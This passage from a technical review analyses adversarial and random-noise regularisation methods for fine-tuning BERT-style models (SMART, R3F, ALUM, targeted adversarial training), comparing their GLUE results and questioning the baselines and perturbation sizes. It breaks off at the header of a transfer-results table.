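How far back the average reaches depends on the size of the dataset. With batches of 32 and six epochs, both within the settings that Jiang and colleagues list, training on RTE would take about 470 updates, and the starting parameters would still make up about 40% of the average at the end. Training on MNLI would take over 70,000 updates, and the starting parameters' share would shrink to almost nothing early on. The term therefore holds the model close to its starting point on a small task but only mildly slows its changes on a large one.

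### What each part contributes

Jiang and colleagues removed each component of SMART in turn and tested the effect with BERT-base on development data. The MRPC figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the rest are accuracies.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Full SMART | Without the smoothness penalty | Without the proximal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 85.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
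| RTE | 63.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

On MNLI, most of the gain comes from the penalty, which adds 0.9 points alone. The proximal term alone adds 0.3, and together they add 1.1. On RTE, the penalty alone adds 7.7 points and the proximal term alone adds 7.3, a difference of one example out of 277. Using both adds no more than the penalty alone. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the components complement each other, which is fair for MNLI, but on RTE either one can nearly replace the other. MRPC, the other small task, shows the same overlap.

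A large model trained on 2,500 examples may need some regularisation, with the kind hardly mattering. The long memory of the running average on small tasks fits this. Alternatively, the baseline may be weak. The table gives one score per version with no spread, and all three RTE gains are measured from the same baseline of 63.5%, so an unlucky baseline run would inflate them all equally. BERT-base scored 66.4% on the RTE *test* set in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues. The two sets aren't interchangeable, but the difference suggests that 63.5% is on the low side.

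More training data improved RTE accuracy far more than either component did. MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained on several GLUE tasks at once, scored 79.1% on the task without any penalty and 81.2% with SMART.

On mismatched MNLI, whose genres don't appear in the training data, SMART raised BERT-base from 84.4% to 86.0%, a slightly larger gain than on the matched set. With RoBERTa-large, SMART scored 91.1% on matched MNLI and 92.0% on RTE, compared with FreeLB's 90.6% and 88.1%. FreeLB scored higher on QQP and CoLA. It also led on RTE in GLUE's hidden test set, with 88.7% to SMART's 87.9%, although FreeLB had the advantage of being an ensemble there.

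### Does the perturbation have to be adversarial?

The search for the worst perturbation makes up most of SMART's extra cost. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, dropped it. Their method, R3F, keeps the symmetrised KL penalty but computes it at a single random perturbation $z$:

$$L\big(f(x;\theta),y\big)+\lambda\,D_s\big(f(x;\theta),\,f(x+z;\theta)\big).$$

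The noise is normal or uniform, with a scale of $10^{-5}$. By the R3F paper's count, which assumes that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, a training step takes as much compute as 3 forward passes for ordinary fine-tuning, 4 for R3F and 6 for SMART with one search step. A variant, R4F, also rescales the weights of the final layer so that the layer can't magnify a change in the representation it receives.

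The R3F paper attributes the gains to less *representational collapse*, the loss during fine-tuning of general information the model learned in pre-training. To measure this loss, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained only a new linear layer for each of six other GLUE tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning left the least useful representations. SMART did better, and R3F or R4F did best on every task.

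Aghajanyan and colleagues also ran SMART themselves on RoBERTa-large. These are their median development scores over ten seeds. They trained the ordinary baseline for longer and with a corrected optimiser.

| Training | MNLI | QQP | RTE | QNLI | MRPC | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, improved | 90.8 | 92.1 | 87.4 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 68.4 | 96.9 |
| SMART | 90.85 | 91.7 | 89.5 | 94.8 | 83.9 | 69.4 | 96.6 |
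| R3F | 91.10 | 92.1 | 88.4 | 95.1 | 91.2 | 70.6 | 96.2 |
| R4F | 90.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 | 94.8 | 90.1 | 70.1 | 96.8 |

R3F leads SMART on five of the seven tasks. Its largest lead by far is 7.3 points on MRPC, where SMART scored worse than ordinary fine-tuning and about five points below the 89.2% that Jiang and colleagues had published. Something probably went wrong in those SMART runs. On the other tasks the two methods are within 1.2 points of each other, and SMART is ahead on RTE. Aghajanyan and colleagues write that R3F and R4F improve on both ordinary baselines throughout, but in their own results the improved baseline has the highest median on SST-2.

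A near tie is still surprising, because the two penalties should differ greatly in size. An adversarial perturbation moves every number in the direction that increases $g\cdot\delta$, while random movements mostly cancel. If all $N$ entries of $g$ are equally large, the two-label formula gives an adversarial penalty $N$ times the average random one. For thirty word pieces in RoBERTa-large, $N$ is about 31,000. The ratio is smaller when a few entries are much larger than the rest, but the weights can't offset a ratio near 31,000, since Aghajanyan and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 and Jiang and colleagues from 1 to 5.

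A penalty that weak would probably have very little effect on the model. R3F's gains may then come from the tuning, or from dropout. If the clean and noisy passes use different dropout masks, their predictions differ even without noise, and the penalty mostly trains the model to be consistent across masks. That could help, but it would be little evidence that noise in the embeddings does.

R3F did less well in an independent test. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, compared it with well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-large on 13 tasks, averaging five successful runs. R3F scored higher on six tasks, lower on five and the same on two. On RTE it scored 70.4%, against 70.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. A simpler baseline, which added noise of the same scale and trained on the original label with no KL penalty,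 beat R3F on eleven of the tasks. They left out SMART and FreeLB on the grounds that R3F had already outperformed both, so their results don't show whether an adversarial search would have done better.

More recent work compares adversarial perturbations with NEFTune, which adds uniform random noise to the embeddings and trains on the usual answers. Random noise alone can make a large difference for models that generate text. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) cites a rise from 29.79% to 64.69% for the language model LLaMA-2-7B on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to reference replies.

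Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, argue that random noise should be a much weaker regulariser than adversarial perturbations. In a high-dimensional space, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, including the gradient, so on average it barely changes the loss. Their method takes one adversarial step along the gradient's sign and trains on the gold label there. They fine-tuned only a small set of parameters, a common way to save memory, on small training sets.

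Their results depend heavily on the task. On Banking77, a dataset of customer questions to a bank, the adversarial version beat both ordinary training and NEFTune by 3 to 8 points when they deleted, swapped or replaced a word in each test sentence. On BLESS, which asks how two words are related, the methods had almost the same accuracy under spelling errors. When a letter was deleted, accuracy was 60.7% after ordinary training, 60.8% after adversarial training and 61.2% after NEFTune, with spreads of one to two points.

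The size of the perturbation mattered at least as much as its direction. With BERT-base and 1,000 Banking77 examples, clean accuracy was 66.4% without perturbations, 67.4% with SMART's bound of $10^{-5}$, 72.9% with $10^{-4}$, and 63.0% with $10^{-3}$. Cohen and colleagues chose $10^{-4}$ because of these scores, so the 6.5-point gain partly reflects picking the best of several settings. The gain also depended on the kind of fine-tuning. In another low-data test on Banking77, adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 23.6 points when they trained a small set of added parameters and by 1.3 points when they trained the whole model.

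They also ran FreeLB and SMART on two question-answering tasks in which a model writes the answer, with 200 training examples each. The scores are exact match for SQuAD, whose questions are about encyclopedia passages, and F1 for TweetQA, whose questions are about tweets.

| Training | SQuAD | TweetQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.92 | 68.09 |
| NEFTune (random noise) | 59.72 | 69.34 |
| FreeLB | 57.00 | 76.57 |
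| SMART | 52.64 | 66.71 |

SMART scores below both ordinary training and random noise on both tasks. Jiang and colleagues developed it for choosing among a few labels, and Cohen and colleagues were promoting their own method, so these runs may understate SMART's performance. FreeLB's result reverses between the tasks, which makes a general ranking of adversarial and random noise hard to justify.

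All these comparisons change more than the direction of the perturbation. SMART has a proximal term that R3F lacks, and NEFTune uses a different noise scale from the adversarial methods. The cleanest evidence on direction is still the film-review experiment of Miyato and colleagues, where VAT lowered the error further than random perturbations of comparable size. That experiment used a much older kind of model and much larger perturbations than SMART's. The adversarial direction can clearly help, but none of these studies has shown that it does for SMART's settings on GLUE.

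### Moving the penalty into pre-training

SMART and R3F act only during fine-tuning. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* introduces ALUM, which applies the smoothness penalty during pre-training, when the model learns from unlabelled text. BERT's main pre-training task is to fill in hidden words, and often several words would fit. Ordinary adversarial training would push the model towards the original word, while the VAT penalty only pushes it to keep its prediction stable. The paper reports that the VAT penalty works better in pre-training for this reason.

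ALUM trains BERT-base in the ordinary way for the first 500,000 steps, then adds the penalty with a weight of 10 for the next 500,000. It leaves out the proximal term, which the paper found largely unnecessary with this schedule. The experiment also includes a control model trained for 1.6 million ordinary steps, which took about as long, to check that the gain doesn't come from longer computation. All three models then went through ordinary fine-tuning.

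| Pre-training of BERT-base | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | Adversarial NLI | Adversarial SQuAD (F1) | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 84.4 | 47.4 | 54.0 | 39.5 |
| Ordinary, longer | 85.0 | 84.8 | 47.8 | 56.2 | 40.3 |
| ALUM | 85.8 | 86.1 | 50.1 | 60.4 | 44.0 |

On matched MNLI, extra training time accounts for 0.5 of the 1.3 points, which leaves 0.8 for the penalty. The result is similar for RoBERTa-large, where another 100,000 ordinary steps raised the MNLI score only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while the same number of ALUM steps raised it to 90.9%.

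It is less certain that these gains come from an adversarial search. ALUM uses SMART's bound, noise scale and step size, but its published algorithm doesn't rescale the gradient before the step. The gradient is nearly zero close to the clean input, so a step of a thousandth of it would hardly move the perturbation from its random start. The code may well include the rescaling, but if it follows the published algorithm, ALUM is much closer to R3F than to SMART.

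The last three columns are the paper's evidence for robustness. Adversarial NLI, on which Jiang and colleagues also tested SMART, consists of inference examples that people wrote to fool existing models. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a scene, and the wrong endings were selected because they were hard for models to reject. Neither dataset's inputs are adapted to the model being tested, and the fine-tuning data for Adversarial NLI included its own training set. The results are therefore closer to clean accuracy on hard examples than to accuracy under attack.

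For RoBERTa-large, the paper reports a rise from 49.7% to 57.0% on the Adversarial NLI test set. The baseline is a published figure, but Jiang and colleagues report a test score of 53.7% for what appears to be the same model, which would reduce the gain from 7.3 points to 3.3. The BERT-base comparison is safer because all three scores come from the paper's own tests. In that comparison, ALUM beats the longer-trained control by 2.3 points.

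Adversarial SQuAD, the test closest to an attack, adds a misleading sentence to the passage that contains the answer. ALUM beats the control by 4.2 points of F1 on these passages, compared with 1.2 on unaltered ones. Smoothness around each embedding can't explain this directly, since an inserted sentence lies outside any perturbation ball and ALUM never trained on anything like it. The penalty seems to have improved the model's reading in some broader way, but the misleading sentence still lowers its F1 from 90.8 to 60.4.

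## How targeted adversarial training works

FreeLB pushes a model's prediction away from the gold label, and SMART pushes it away from the model's own prediction on the clean input, but neither specifies which other label to push it towards. Pereira and colleagues based TAT on the observation that a model predicts some wrong labels more often than others. After ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT misclassified entailment and contradiction pairs as neutral more often than as each other. This is roughly as expected, since a model that misses the link between two sentences will tend to predict neutral, the label for a hypothesis that may or may not be true. TAT aims more of its perturbations at the common errors.

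Attacks that seek a chosen wrong answer were already familiar in computer vision. Pereira and colleagues cite earlier work by Dong and colleagues (2018), who added momentum to the attacker's search, and by Tramèr and colleagues (2017). Pereira and colleagues write that TAT is, to their knowledge, the first use of targeted adversarial training in language processing.

### One training step

For each training example, the program does the following:

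1. It draws a starting perturbation $\delta$ from a normal distribution with a small variance.
2. It draws a target label $y_t$ from the wrong labels, favouring those that the model often gives by mistake.
3. It runs the perturbed input through the network and computes how the loss for the *target* label changes with $\delta$.
4. It moves $\delta$ in the direction that lowers this loss, and cuts back any entry that exceeds the bound $\epsilon$.
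5. After K rounds of steps 3 and 4, it updates the parameters to reduce the ordinary loss on the clean input plus a penalty for any change in the prediction between the clean and the perturbed input.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\big(\delta-\eta\,\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y_t)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. FreeLB has a plus sign here and the gold label in place of $y_t$. It climbs the loss for the right answer, whereas TAT descends the loss for a wrong one, which makes that wrong answer more probable. Step 5 uses SMART's objective without the proximal term, and Pereira and colleagues give the penalty a weight of 1. They point out that the same choice of target would also work with ordinary adversarial training, where the model has to predict the gold label at the perturbed input, but they concentrate on the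 version with the penalty.

When SMART's penalty is used with a targeted search, the search requires the gold label to identify which labels are wrong. TAT's penalty therefore can't use unlabelled text, although SMART's could in principle.

Unlike SMART, TAT also uses different quantities for the search and the penalty. SMART searches for the perturbation with the largest divergence and then trains the model to reduce that divergence, which fits the min-max scheme of Mądry and colleagues. TAT searches for the perturbation that makes $y_t$ most probable and then penalises the divergence there. An exact search for the largest divergence would always give a penalty at least as large as TAT's. The argument for TAT therefore has to be that some changes of prediction are more worth suppressing than others of the same size, rather than that its attacker is stronger.

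TAT doesn't need its random start because the loss for a wrong label, unlike SMART's divergence, normally has a nonzero gradient at the clean input. This matters little if the program rescales every gradient to a fixed size, but a great deal otherwise.

Pereira and colleagues found one search step (K = 1) sufficient for both TAT and their VAT baseline, and reported that training takes about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Drawing a label adds almost no time. They call FreeLB significantly slower because it typically needs two to five steps. However, FreeLB needs only K passes in total, so it should take about as long as TAT when K = 2, the value Zhu and colleagues used on MNLI.

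### The error tally

The running record of mistakes, $e(y,y_t)$, estimates how often the model currently predicts $y_t$ when the gold label is $y$. Here is an invented tally for MNLI:

| Gold label | Called entailment | Called neutral | Called contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 50 | 10 |
| Neutral | 45 | – | 35 |
| Contradiction | 20 | 60 | – |

When a contradiction pair comes up, the program looks at the last row. The model has made 80 errors on such pairs, 60 of them to neutral and 20 to entailment, so it draws neutral with a probability of 75% and entailment with 25%. In general,

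$$\Pr(y_t\mid y)=\frac{e(y,y_t)}{\sum_{k\neq y}e(y,k)}.$$

The division makes each row independent of the others. If the model made ten times as many errors on contradiction pairs, split the same way between the wrong labels, the target probabilities would not change. Every training example gets one perturbation per visit, however hard its label is. TAT therefore favors frequent errors only when choosing between the wrong labels for a given example, and doesn't give extra perturbations to the labels or examples that are hardest for the model.

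All entries start out equal, and the program updates them in each epoch (one pass through the training data). With three labels, each wrong label is therefore chosen half the time at first. Pereira and colleagues trained for at most six epochs, so if the first update comes at the end of the first epoch, at least a sixth of the training uses targets unrelated to the model's errors. They don't specify how the update weighs old errors against new ones, or whether the program counts errors on the training data. If it does, the tally may come to differ from the errors the model makes on new text, since a model that has nearly memorised its training examples can make different mistakes on them.

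In practice such details may not matter much. In what they call an oracle experiment, Pereira and colleagues filled in the tally from the errors of an ordinarily trained model instead of updating it during training, and the results were similar. The running tally may soon resemble the fixed one, or the exact proportions may hardly affect the outcome. The paper does not report a run with the tally kept uniform throughout training, which would have distinguished between these explanations and separated the benefit of targeting *some* wrong label from the benefit of targeting a frequent one.

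### A worked example

Suppose the model assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to contradiction, neutral and entailment for a pair whose correct label is contradiction. Logits are a network's scores before it converts them to probabilities. Here the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the ordinary loss is $-\log 0.665 = 0.41$.

The loss for any label $k$ has a simple gradient with respect to the logits, namely the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for $k$. An untargeted attacker climbs this gradient for the gold label, and a targeted attacker descends it for the target. If the attackers could move the logits directly, they would move them in these directions:

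| Step | Contradiction (gold) | Neutral | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from contradiction | −0.335 | +0.245 | +0.090 |
| Towards neutral | −0.665 | +0.755 | −0.090 |
| Towards entailment | −0.665 | −0.245 | +0.910 |

The untargeted step raises the scores of both wrong labels, and it raises neutral 2.7 times as much as entailment because the model gives neutral 2.7 times the probability. An untargeted attack therefore already favors the wrong label that the model is closest to choosing on this example. A targeted step raises only its target's score and lowers the scores of both other labels.

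The directions are closely related. If the two targeted steps are averaged with weights in proportion to the model's probabilities (73% for neutral, 27% for entailment), the result is exactly the untargeted step, only longer. This holds for any number of labels. In symbols, with $p_k$ the probability of label $k$, $t_k$ the targeted step towards it and $u$ the untargeted step,

$$\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,t_k=p_y\,u.$$

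TAT draws its targets with weights of 75% and 25%. Its average step is (−0.665, +0.505, +0.160), and the untargeted step, scaled to have the same first component, is (−0.665, +0.486, +0.179). The tally barely changes the average direction in this example.

Targeting changes the step more when an example's most likely error differs from the most common error for its class in the dataset. Suppose the second contradiction pair now has logits of 2 for contradiction, 0 for neutral and 1 for entailment, making entailment the model's second choice. The untargeted step, scaled as before, is (−0.665, +0.179, +0.486), which mostly raises entailment. TAT still targets neutral three times out of four, because most errors on contradiction examples in the dataset are neutral predictions. Its average step is (−0.665, +0.660, +0.005), which barely changes entailment.

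It isn't obvious which of these is better, and I know of nothing in the paper's experiments that settles it. The model's own probabilities are specific to each pair, while the tally reflects only what tends to happen to pairs with the same label, so continuing to push the second pair towards neutral seems to ignore useful information. But the probabilities come from an example the model is training on. Once the model gives the gold label 99.9%, the split of the remaining 0.1% may be a poor guide to its errors on similar but unfamiliar pairs, and a pattern pooled over thousands of errors could be more reliable.

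The averages also obscure the individual steps, because TAT picks one label per visit and the penalty grows with the square of the change in prediction. For a move of length 0.1 in the logits of the first pair, the penalty is about 0.0036 towards neutral and 0.0016 towards entailment. The worst direction of that length, which SMART searches for, gives a penalty of 0.0037 and shifts the prediction almost entirely between contradiction and neutral. On this pair, SMART's penalty would therefore already mainly address the confusion with neutral that TAT singles out, and TAT would add occasional steps towards entailment, the milder confusion. Real searches move embeddings, so the network determines which changes in the logits are possible, and the figures could differ.

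Suppose TAT has drawn neutral as the target and the perturbation moves the logits by half of the step in the table. The probabilities become 0.518 for contradiction, 0.388 for neutral and 0.094 for entailment. The symmetrised divergence from the clean prediction is 0.10, so the program updates the parameters to reduce a total of 0.41 + 0.10 = 0.51. Reducing the first term makes contradiction more probable on the clean pair, while reducing the second makes the prediction less sensitive to this perturbation. Neither term directly trains the model to label the perturbed pair a contradiction.

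### Two labels leave nothing to choose

On a two-label task there is one wrong label, and the tally gives it a probability of 100% whatever the counts are. The step towards it also turns out to be the step away from the gold label. Let $p$ be the probability of the gold label and $g$ the gradient of its log-odds with respect to the embeddings. Then the two steps are

$$\underbrace{\nabla_\delta(-\log p)=-(1-p)\,g}_{\text{away from the gold label}},\qquad \underbrace{-\nabla_\delta\big(-\log(1-p)\big)=-p\,g}_{\text{towards the other label}}.$$

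Both point along $-g$. Only their lengths differ, by a factor of $p/(1-p)$, and rescaling the gradient removes that difference.

SMART's search moves along either $g$ or $-g$, and for small perturbations the penalty is the same in both directions. TAT and SMART's penalty should therefore be nearly equivalent on a two-label task, provided both searches work as intended. Yet Pereira and colleagues report higher development scores for TAT than for VAT on all six two-label GLUE tasks they tested. The choice among wrong labels cannot explain these differences, because each example in a two-label task has only one wrong label.

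Among the GLUE tasks, then, the choice could matter only for MNLI and STS-B. STS-B has a continuous score instead of labels, so Pereira and colleagues divide its range into ten bins and keep the tally over bins. They draw a wrong bin, then pick a random value within it as the target. If scores run from 1 to 5, each bin is 0.4 wide, and a sentence pair with a gold score of 3.9 falls in the bin from 3.8 to 4.2. The program might draw the bin below it, pick 3.52, and search for a perturbation that moves the model's score closer to 3.52.

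But the model still outputs a single number, which a small perturbation can only raise or lower. The ten bins therefore reduce to two choices, up or down, and the squared penalty is much the same for a small rise as for a small fall. If the perturbations are as small as the paper's settings imply, MNLI is the only GLUE task where the tally can make much difference.

### How far a perturbation can move a word

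Pereira and colleagues take over SMART's bound of $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ on each number in the embeddings. BERT-base has 768 numbers per word piece, so the perturbation of one word piece has a Euclidean length of at most

$$\sqrt{768}\times 10^{-5}\approx 2.8\times 10^{-4}.$$

For a text of thirty word pieces, the limit is about 0.0015.

Like SMART's bound, this one is tiny compared with the distances between word pieces that *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports for BERT-tiny, where even the two closest are 3,000 times as far apart as the bound. BERT-base may well differ, but its distances would have to be thousands of times smaller before TAT could reach another word. The same paper uses larger bounds, 0.001 to 0.002, to guarantee a model's behaviour around a single input, and reports that these are 3–7% of the distance to the nearest word-piece swap.

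Settings in related work also suggest that TAT's perturbations are small. *SemRoDe* gives 0.5 as the usual perturbation size in adversarial training and describes it as small compared with a word substitution. *Adversarial Training for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with BERT* (2020) tried five sizes from 0.01 to 5.0. Most improved on the baseline, and the smallest gave smaller but more consistent gains. If these sizes are Euclidean lengths for a whole text, the smallest is still six or seven times TAT's limit for thirty word pieces. Noise can be much larger than that without turning one word into another. *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT* (2021) adds noise to embeddings to hide what a user typed, but a search for the nearest word piece could still recover the original after noise that the paper describes as large.

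A perturbation this small preserves the meaning of the sentence, which word substitutions often fail to do, but it may be too small to have much effect. Near the clean input, the penalty shrinks with the square of the perturbation, so a tenth of the size gives a hundredth of the penalty. Shifting the log-odds of a label by 0.1 on a thirty-piece text would require an average slope of about 0.43 across all the numbers in the embeddings, with the perturbation following the sign of each slope. On a two-label task with the gold label at 0.665, that shift would add a penalty of about 0.002, compared with an ordinary loss of 0.41. Cohen and colleagues preferred a bound ten times larger, $10^{-4}$, partly because it was large enough to raise the loss consistently.

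### The step size and the missing normalisation

The step size is larger than the bound. Pereira and colleagues say they follow Jiang and colleagues in setting $\eta = 10^{-4}$, although Jiang and colleagues list $10^{-3}$. The effect of this step size depends on whether the program rescales the gradient first.

SMART's published algorithm divides the gradient by its largest entry. With that rule and TAT's step size, a step's largest entry is ten times the bound. The projection then cuts back every entry whose slope is more than a fifth of the steepest, so the oversized step is harmless, as it is in SMART.

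TAT's published algorithm has no such division. Read literally, it multiplies the raw gradient by $10^{-4}$, so an entry of the perturbation moves by the full width of the bound only if its gradient is at least about 0.1. Where gradients are much smaller, the perturbation stays close to its random start, and TAT resembles R3F, which replaced the adversarial search with random noise.

Omitting normalisation would weaken the VAT baseline more than TAT. Near the clean input, the slope of SMART's divergence is proportional to the perturbation, which starts at around $10^{-5}$, while the slope of TAT's loss has no such factor. Without normalisation, TAT's search could therefore move the perturbation appreciably while VAT's search left it close to its random starting point. Comparing the two methods would then partly mean comparing adversarial perturbations with random ones, which could explain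 why TAT also beats VAT on two-label tasks.

The gradient's length also affects how much each example is perturbed. If the model assigns 99% probability to the gold label of a two-label example, an unnormalized gradient step towards the wrong label is 99 times as long as one away from the gold label. With such steps, untargeted training on the gold label would barely perturb examples that the model has learned well, while TAT would keep perturbing them.

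The code should show which algorithm Pereira and colleagues ran. They promised to release it in the repository of MT-DNN, the toolkit they built on. The repository's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), includes a command for SMART but doesn't mention TAT, even though the repository was last changed in March 2024, almost three years after the paper. The code may still include TAT.

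In Schneider's *smart pytorch* (2022), an independent implementation of SMART, the order of two operations greatly affects the size of the perturbation. The program adds the scaled gradient to the random noise and then divides the sum by its largest entry. SMART's routine in the MT-DNN repository appears to use the same order. The division scales up each word piece's perturbation until its largest entry is close to 1, which is 100,000 times the published bound of $10^{-5}$. The epsilon setting only prevents division by zero, although the documentation describes it as a limit on the noise.

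If the gradient contributes little to the sum, the result is random noise. For a model with 768 numbers per embedding, that noise has a length of about 8 per word piece, compared with the $2.8\times10^{-4}$ calculated above. Schneider's example for RoBERTa gives the penalty a weight of 0.02, whereas Jiang and colleagues used 1 to 5. The smaller weight would make sense if the perturbations were much larger than the paper describes.

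This doesn't prove that TAT's experiments used large perturbations, but it does mean that the distance calculation, which holds for the algorithm in the paper, may not hold for the program that produced the scores. If the entries were near 1, a perturbation would reach well beyond BERT-tiny's nearest neighbours, and the approximations that make TAT and VAT equivalent on two-label tasks would no longer apply.

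## What targeted adversarial training gained on MNLI, GLUE and other test sets

Pereira and colleagues compared TAT with ordinary fine-tuning, FreeLB and VAT, mostly on BERT-base. They measured clean accuracy on all GLUE tasks except WNLI, and transfer accuracy on four other English inference datasets and on inference in fifteen languages. TAT had the highest score in almost every comparison. VAT applies the same kind of penalty but doesn't target a particular wrong answer, so TAT's lead over VAT is the best available measure of what targeting adds. That lead is usually much smaller than VAT's lead over ordinary fine-tuning.

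### Clean accuracy on GLUE

The table gives scores on development data. The CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the other task scores are accuracies. The last column is for BERT-large after ordinary fine-tuning. BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base.

| Task | Ordinary | FreeLB | VAT | TAT | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 84.5 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
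| MNLI mismatched | 84.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 86.2 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| MRPC | 84.1 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 88.2 | 85.8 |
| CoLA | 54.7 | 59.1 | 58.2 | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| STS-B | 89.2 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 89.6 |
| Average | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 84.0 |

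Targeted adversarial training (TAT) raises the average GLUE score by 2.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but virtual adversarial training (VAT) alone raises it by 2.2. On MNLI, targeting accounts for 0.7 of the 1.7 points gained on matched data and only 0.2 of the 1.5 gained on mismatched data. FreeLB, another adversarial training method, scores higher than TAT on CoLA.

Pereira and colleagues emphasise that BERT-base with TAT performs about as well as BERT-large. This could be useful because TAT adds computation only during training, while a larger model needs more computation every time someone runs it. However, VAT already comes within 0.3 points of BERT-large's average. On GLUE's hidden test set, TAT averaged 82.8 and BERT-large 82.4, but BERT-large scored higher on five of the eight tasks, including MNLI. Pereira and colleagues also name RTE among the small tasks on which TAT beats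 the larger model "by a large margin". TAT's lead on the RTE development data is 1.5 points, or four examples, and on the test set BERT-large scored higher, at 70.1% to 69.7%.

GLUE limits the number of test submissions, so Pereira and colleagues submitted only TAT and compared it with published scores for ordinary fine-tuning. TAT scored 85.8% on matched MNLI, compared with 84.6% for fine-tuning, and its average score was 2.8 points higher. They have no test scores for VAT, but Zhu and colleagues had already submitted BERT-base with FreeLB. TAT scored 0.1 points higher than FreeLB on matched MNLI, 0.4 points lower on RTE and 4.7 points higher on MRPC. MRPC has only two labels, so the choice among wrong labels can't explain that 4.7-point lead.

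None of these scores was close to the best available when the paper appeared in June 2021. By December 2019, T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, was listed on the GLUE leaderboard with 92.0% on matched MNLI, the same as the leaderboard's figure for human performance. The BERT-base results are useful for comparing training methods, but they are now a record of what a small model could do at the time.

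### A lead on tasks with nothing to target

Targeting should make little difference on the six two-label tasks or on STS-B if the perturbations are as small as the paper states, so these seven tasks are an unplanned control. If TAT's advantage came from choosing which wrong label to target, it should appear on MNLI and largely disappear on the other seven tasks.

Targeted adversarial training (TAT) leads virtual adversarial training (VAT) by 0.45 points on MNLI and 0.55 points on the two-label tasks, using the mean where a task has two scores. About nine tenths of its lead in the GLUE average comes from tasks other than MNLI. A third of the lead comes from RTE, where TAT is ahead by four examples out of 277.

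Something other than the target must have helped TAT on these tasks, and one possible explanation lies in the baselines. All twelve scores for ordinary fine-tuning, including secondary scores omitted from the table above, are identical to those that Jiang and colleagues published for their BERT-base baseline in 2019. The VAT scores are identical to those of SMART on QQP, RTE, QNLI, MRPC and STS-B, but differ on MNLI, CoLA and SST-2. New training runs would be very unlikely to reproduce so many scores to the decimal, especially on RTE. The two papers share two authors, Xiaodong Liu and Jianfeng Gao, and Pereira and colleagues most likely reused the earlier results.

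Reusing results saves computation, but the training set-up had changed:

| Setting | Jiang and colleagues | Pereira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam or RAdam | Adamax with Lookahead |
| Learning rates tried | 0.00001 to 0.00005 | 0.00005 and 0.0001 |
| Dropout on MNLI | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Penalty weight | 1, 3 or 5 | 1 |
| Proximal term | yes | no |

Lookahead regularly moves the parameters partway back towards an earlier point, which steadies training and could raise accuracy by itself. If the baselines came from the older set-up, some of TAT's lead may come from the optimiser or the learning rate. The reused VAT scores would also reflect SMART's proximal term, since they match the full method's scores on QNLI and MRPC, not those of the version without that term.

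The size of TAT's lead fits this account only loosely. TAT leads by an average of 0.64 points on the five tasks where the VAT scores match SMART's, and by 0.35 points on the three where they differ, for which Pereira and colleagues probably ran VAT themselves. Without RTE, the first average drops to 0.45. Compared with the SMART scores that Jiang and colleagues published, TAT would be slightly behind on mismatched MNLI (85.9% against 86.0%) and on CoLA (58.5 against 59.1).

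On MNLI, the comparison with VAT is probably fair, and this is the only task where the tally shows much difference between methods. The differences could still be due to luck, because Pereira and colleagues give one score per method and task, with no spread or number of runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports 100 fine-tuning runs of BERT on MNLI, all of which scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the development set. The ordinary baseline of 84.5% is therefore a good run, and VAT, FreeLB and TAT all score higher than the best of the hundred, so the gain from adversarial training on MNLI looks real.

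The gain from targeting is harder to distinguish from chance. If the hundred scores follow a normal distribution, a range of 1.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.24, and the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.34. TAT's lead of 0.7 on matched MNLI, or 69 examples out of 9,815, is about twice that, but its lead of 0.2 on mismatched MNLI could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence that targeting helps, and a few more runs of each method would have settled the question.

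### Transfer to captions, science questions and clinical notes

To test transfer, Pereira and colleagues trained BERT-base on MNLI and evaluated it on other inference datasets without further training. SNLI's premises are image captions. SciTail's hypotheses come from science exam questions and their answers, and its premises are web sentences that often share many words with the hypotheses. MedNLI's premises come from patients' clinical notes, and clinicians wrote its hypotheses. HANS consists of artificial sentence pairs that expose a particular kind of shortcut.

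| Test set | Ordinary | FreeLB | VAT | TAT | VAT's lead over ordinary | TAT's lead over VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
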